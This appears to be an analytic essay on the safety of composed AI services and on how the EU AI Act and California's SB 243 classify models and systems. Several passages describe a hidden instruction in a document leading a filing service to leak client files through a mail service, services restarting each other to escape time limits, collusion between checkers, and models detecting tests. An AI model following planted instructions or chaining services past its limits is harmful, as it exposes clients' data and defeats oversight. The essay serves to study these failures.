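This diversity is harder to find if almost every important AI descends from one of a few base models and can inherit that model's faults, as Barnett expected in 2023. He also thought that concentrated development would be easier to control, and that this might roughly offset the danger.

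A small calculation helps explain both of his points. Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of a serious fault this year. If they run on ten unrelated models, the chance that at least one has a serious fault is about 9.6%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If they share one model and any fault comes from that model, both chances are 1%. Sharing a model makes serious faults rarer but much more widespread. This is better if a single failure would be a disaster, since the developer can concentrate its testing on one model, but worse if the services are supposed to check or replace each other.

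Drexler and Barnett mostly discussed different dangers. Collusion requires systems to cooperate, while a shared fault can make many services fail in the same way without communicating. Diversity protects against both, so losing it weakens Drexler's argument even if services never collude.

Copies of one model can be somewhat useful as checks on each other. A participant in the 2023 discussion had noticed that GPT-4 could spot its own rule-breaking output when it received the text in a new session, without the prompt that had caused the violation. But a new session doesn't help with a fault that the model has in both sessions, so the participant recommended a checker from a different family of models.

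Even products from rival companies may provide less diversity than a vendor expects. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic says that others do this illicitly with Claude. Two rival products could therefore share faults through their training data, and a vendor who chose them as independent checks might not know.

### Do bounded parts make a bounded whole?

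Drexler's proposal depends on combining many bounded services, but the combination doesn't automatically have the bounds of its parts. Suppose a law firm has a filing service that can read every client's documents but can't send anything outside the firm. The firm also has a mail service that can write to anyone but has no access to documents. Neither can leak a client's files by itself. If the filing service can pass text to the mail service, the two together can send any document to anyone.

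The leak is a possible effect of the two services together but not of either one alone. The services don't need to collude. A hidden instruction in one document might be enough to make the filing service pass on the text, and the mail service would only be working as intended.

Time limits can also disappear when services are combined. A service may always stop after ten minutes, but if its last action can be to start a second service that can restart it, the pair can run forever. Spending limits hold up better because the combined limit is the sum of the individual ones. A hundred services with $20 each can't spend more than $2,000, provided that none of them can start another service.

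In Clymer and colleagues' framework, the developer first argues that no part of the system is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, then identifies ways in which interactions between the parts could cause one. This is a lot of work for a large deployment, which may contain millions of running instances. Even 1,000 services form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. Large groups are a practical concern, since OpenAI's Hugging Face incident involved more than 1,000 agents, according to Eastern Eye.

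A developer can avoid checking every combination of services by restricting what they can pass to each other. The law firm could let the filing service send the mail service only the number of a standard letter and the name of a client from a fixed list. Ordinary software could check the number and the name, and no document could get through, even if the same model ran both services and however bad its dispositions were. But the mail service could then no longer answer a client's question about a document, which may be why the firm wanted it.

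## How law separates general models from narrow products

A legislator has to write a test that inspectors can apply to every vendor's products, whereas a vendor can choose whichever safety argument suits its own. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one test for models and another for the systems built on them.

The law classifies AI models by what they can do. Under the official definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its developer markets it. A general model sold only as a translator is therefore still a general-purpose model.

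The test for systems depends mostly on purpose. A system is "high-risk", and subject to much heavier duties, if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants. The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

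Intended purpose depends on what the provider has written about the product, not on the weights, the harness or the system's behaviour, so it doesn't match any of the three criteria. It is rather like an instruction that the provider gives to the customer instead of the model.

The Act also defines a general-purpose AI *system*, which is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. This definition depends on what the whole product can do, so the harness matters. The hot dog app would not qualify, even with a general model inside. Translator B is a harder case because its vendor offers it for one purpose, but a customer may be able to use it for others by adding instructions to a document.

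### How much training makes a model general

A company cannot easily measure whether a model can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offered a simpler indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computing power. The Commission concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for generality.

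The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using ten times the threshold amount of computing power, is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. The Commission also excludes models for sharpening images or generating music from lyrics, and a sound-effects model that can produce speech but can't keep the content consistent through a brief conversation. Translation is not among the examples, but Translator A would presumably fall outside the definition for the same reason as the transcription model.

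In these examples, what the model can do overrides how much training it had. But the guidelines don't specify how hard to try to elicit other abilities before concluding that a model has only one. This omission hardly matters for Translator A, but it would matter for a general model that a developer had pruned down to translation, since a little retraining might restore some of its other skills.

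The threshold can also miss general models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, less than a quarter of the threshold. Yet one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if they have had large-scale training of this kind. Because the recital and the threshold would classify such a model differently, a company selling it would have to examine what it can do.

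The Act puts the most advanced general-purpose models in a class with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. A filter like the one on Fable 5.1 can help its provider meet the duty to reduce risk but doesn't remove that duty, which seems right for a threat like theft of the weights.

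### When a modified model gets a new provider

Vendors often fine-tune a model they didn't train. According to the European Commission, a vendor becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again computing power, and the modification must use more than a third of the amount used to train the original model. If the vendor can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

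The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so to reach it a vendor would need about a third as many tokens as the original training used. The fine-tuning attack on the filtered biology models and the insecure-code training that broadly changed GPT-4o's conduct both used far fewer. The Commission could still find such a change significant, since the compute threshold is only indicative, but a vendor relying on the threshold would assume it had no new duties.

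Changing a prompt or adding a tool involves no training, so the vendor of Translator B could turn it into Translator C without becoming the provider of a model.

### A general model sold only as a translation tool

Suppose a developer trains a general model with 10²⁴ operations and releases it only inside its own translation app. The developer must still meet the duties for general-purpose models, because the European Commission counts putting a model in a mobile app as placing the model on the market. It has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also meet any duties that apply to the app.

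If a separate vendor rents the model to build Translator B, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the vendor takes on the duties for the system. The vendor's duties are fairly light because general translation is not on the high-risk list. The Act's recitals give translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can stay outside the high-risk class even in a sensitive field. The vendor must still support its staff's understanding of AI and check whether its translations fall under a separate duty to mark AI-generated text.

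Suppose an employer buys Translator B to read foreign job applications. Translating 200 CVs is an ordinary use. But if someone in the personnel department adds a line to each CV asking for a score out of ten, and the employer interviews only the applicants with the highest scores, the employer is using the system to select people for jobs.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer may become subject to a provider's obligations by changing a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. The employer may now have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, arrange human oversight and show that it meets the Act's requirements, even though it hasn't changed the weights or the harness.

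| Situation | Model developer | Translator B's vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor sells it for translation, and the employer uses it for that | Duties for the model | Light duties for the system | Light duties as a user |
| Employer uses it to rank applicants | Duties for the model | Cooperation with the employer, unless it ruled out high-risk uses | Duties of a high-risk provider |
| Vendor sells it for ranking applicants | Duties for the model | Duties of a high-risk provider | Duties of a high-risk user |

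In the middle row, the employer could owe a provider's duties for a system it knows very little about. The original provider normally has to share information and technical access with the new one, but Article 25 removes this duty if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a similar example with Microsoft's Copilot and CV screening. It quotes Scannell, of William Fry, who calls these provisions potentially a "massive time bomb" because companies may become high-risk providers without realising it. The worry is reasonable for products built on general models. An employer could not make the same mistake with Translator A, because its network can't score a CV whatever anyone types into it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on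 Article 25, which may clarify how much a customer has to do to count as changing a system's purpose.

The employer has some time to prepare, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
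| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the list, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. How long a service built on a rented model stays exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. It should count if the rules are meant to establish how the system behaves.

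### Can a provider define the risk away?

If a system's legal class depends on what its provider writes about it, a provider could avoid the duties for high-risk systems by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms and then selling to recruiters.

The EU AI Act usually deals with uses outside a system's intended purpose through the concept of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which covers those a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. But this duty applies only once a system is high-risk. The provider of a hiring system may have to plan for careless recruiters, but the duty doesn't make a translation tool high-risk because recruiters might use it to screen applicants.

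The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 offer a better answer. Under them, the Commission considers everything a provider publishes about its product. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it.

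The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and may set a high bar for providers of general-purpose AI. But the guidelines are not binding, and the final wording may differ from the draft. The Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

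Under the draft, a vendor's exclusion of a use is valid only if it is sincere, though the vendor may still expect a few customers to ignore it. Article 25 makes those customers responsible. This is fair to the vendor, but it protects a rejected job applicant only if somebody finds out what the employer did with its translation tool.

The EU took a stricter approach to systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A ban on these systems applies from 2 December 2026, and a provider can't avoid it by declaring an innocent purpose. According to the recitals to the EU's Omnibus, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

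According to the same recitals, the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images. Having that capability therefore does not by itself breach the ban, and a provider can comply by adding effective safeguards. The recitals' examples include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and training the model to refuse, so a provider can use limits on capabilities, deployment and dispositions.

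### California's exclusion for customer service

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. Among other things, operators must have a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled.

As enacted, the definition of a companion chatbot starts with what the product can do. It must give adaptive, human-like responses, be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. A general model can produce the responses, but sustaining a relationship usually also requires a harness with memory.

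The law then excludes any bot "used only for customer service" or for certain other business purposes. The shop's refund agent would normally be excluded, while a companion app running on identical weights would not. The word "only" leaves some doubt about whose use counts. If a customer talks to the refund agent about his divorce every night, the shop is still offering customer service, but the customer is using the bot for companionship. Under EU law, the analysis would start with the shop's documents, whereas the California wording seems to make the bot's actual use relevant.

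A separate exclusion, for bots in video games, is closer to the deployment criterion. It applies only if the bot is limited to replies about the game and "cannot discuss" subjects such as self-harm. A system prompt telling a general model to stick to the game might not meet the second condition, since the model might still discuss self-harm with a persistent player.

### No class based on disposition

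None of these rules classifies a model or system by its dispositions. Two models with the same capabilities fall into the same class in the EU even if one reliably stays within its assigned scope and the other often leaves it. AI agents also have no legal category of their own, and the European Commission says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. Translators B and C can therefore end up in the same class if their vendors describe both as translation tools, although only Translator C can email a client's files to a stranger.

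A system's dispositions matter in law only after the system has been classified. Refusal training can count as a safeguard under the new ban, and the EU's Code of Practice also covers propensities.

This order has practical reasons. A company can estimate its training computation from its hardware records, and the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. An inspector can find out what a product is sold for by reading its sales brochure. How often a model shows a given disposition is much harder to establish, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested. If the law classified products by disposition, a product could also change legal class whenever its vendor rewrote the system prompt.
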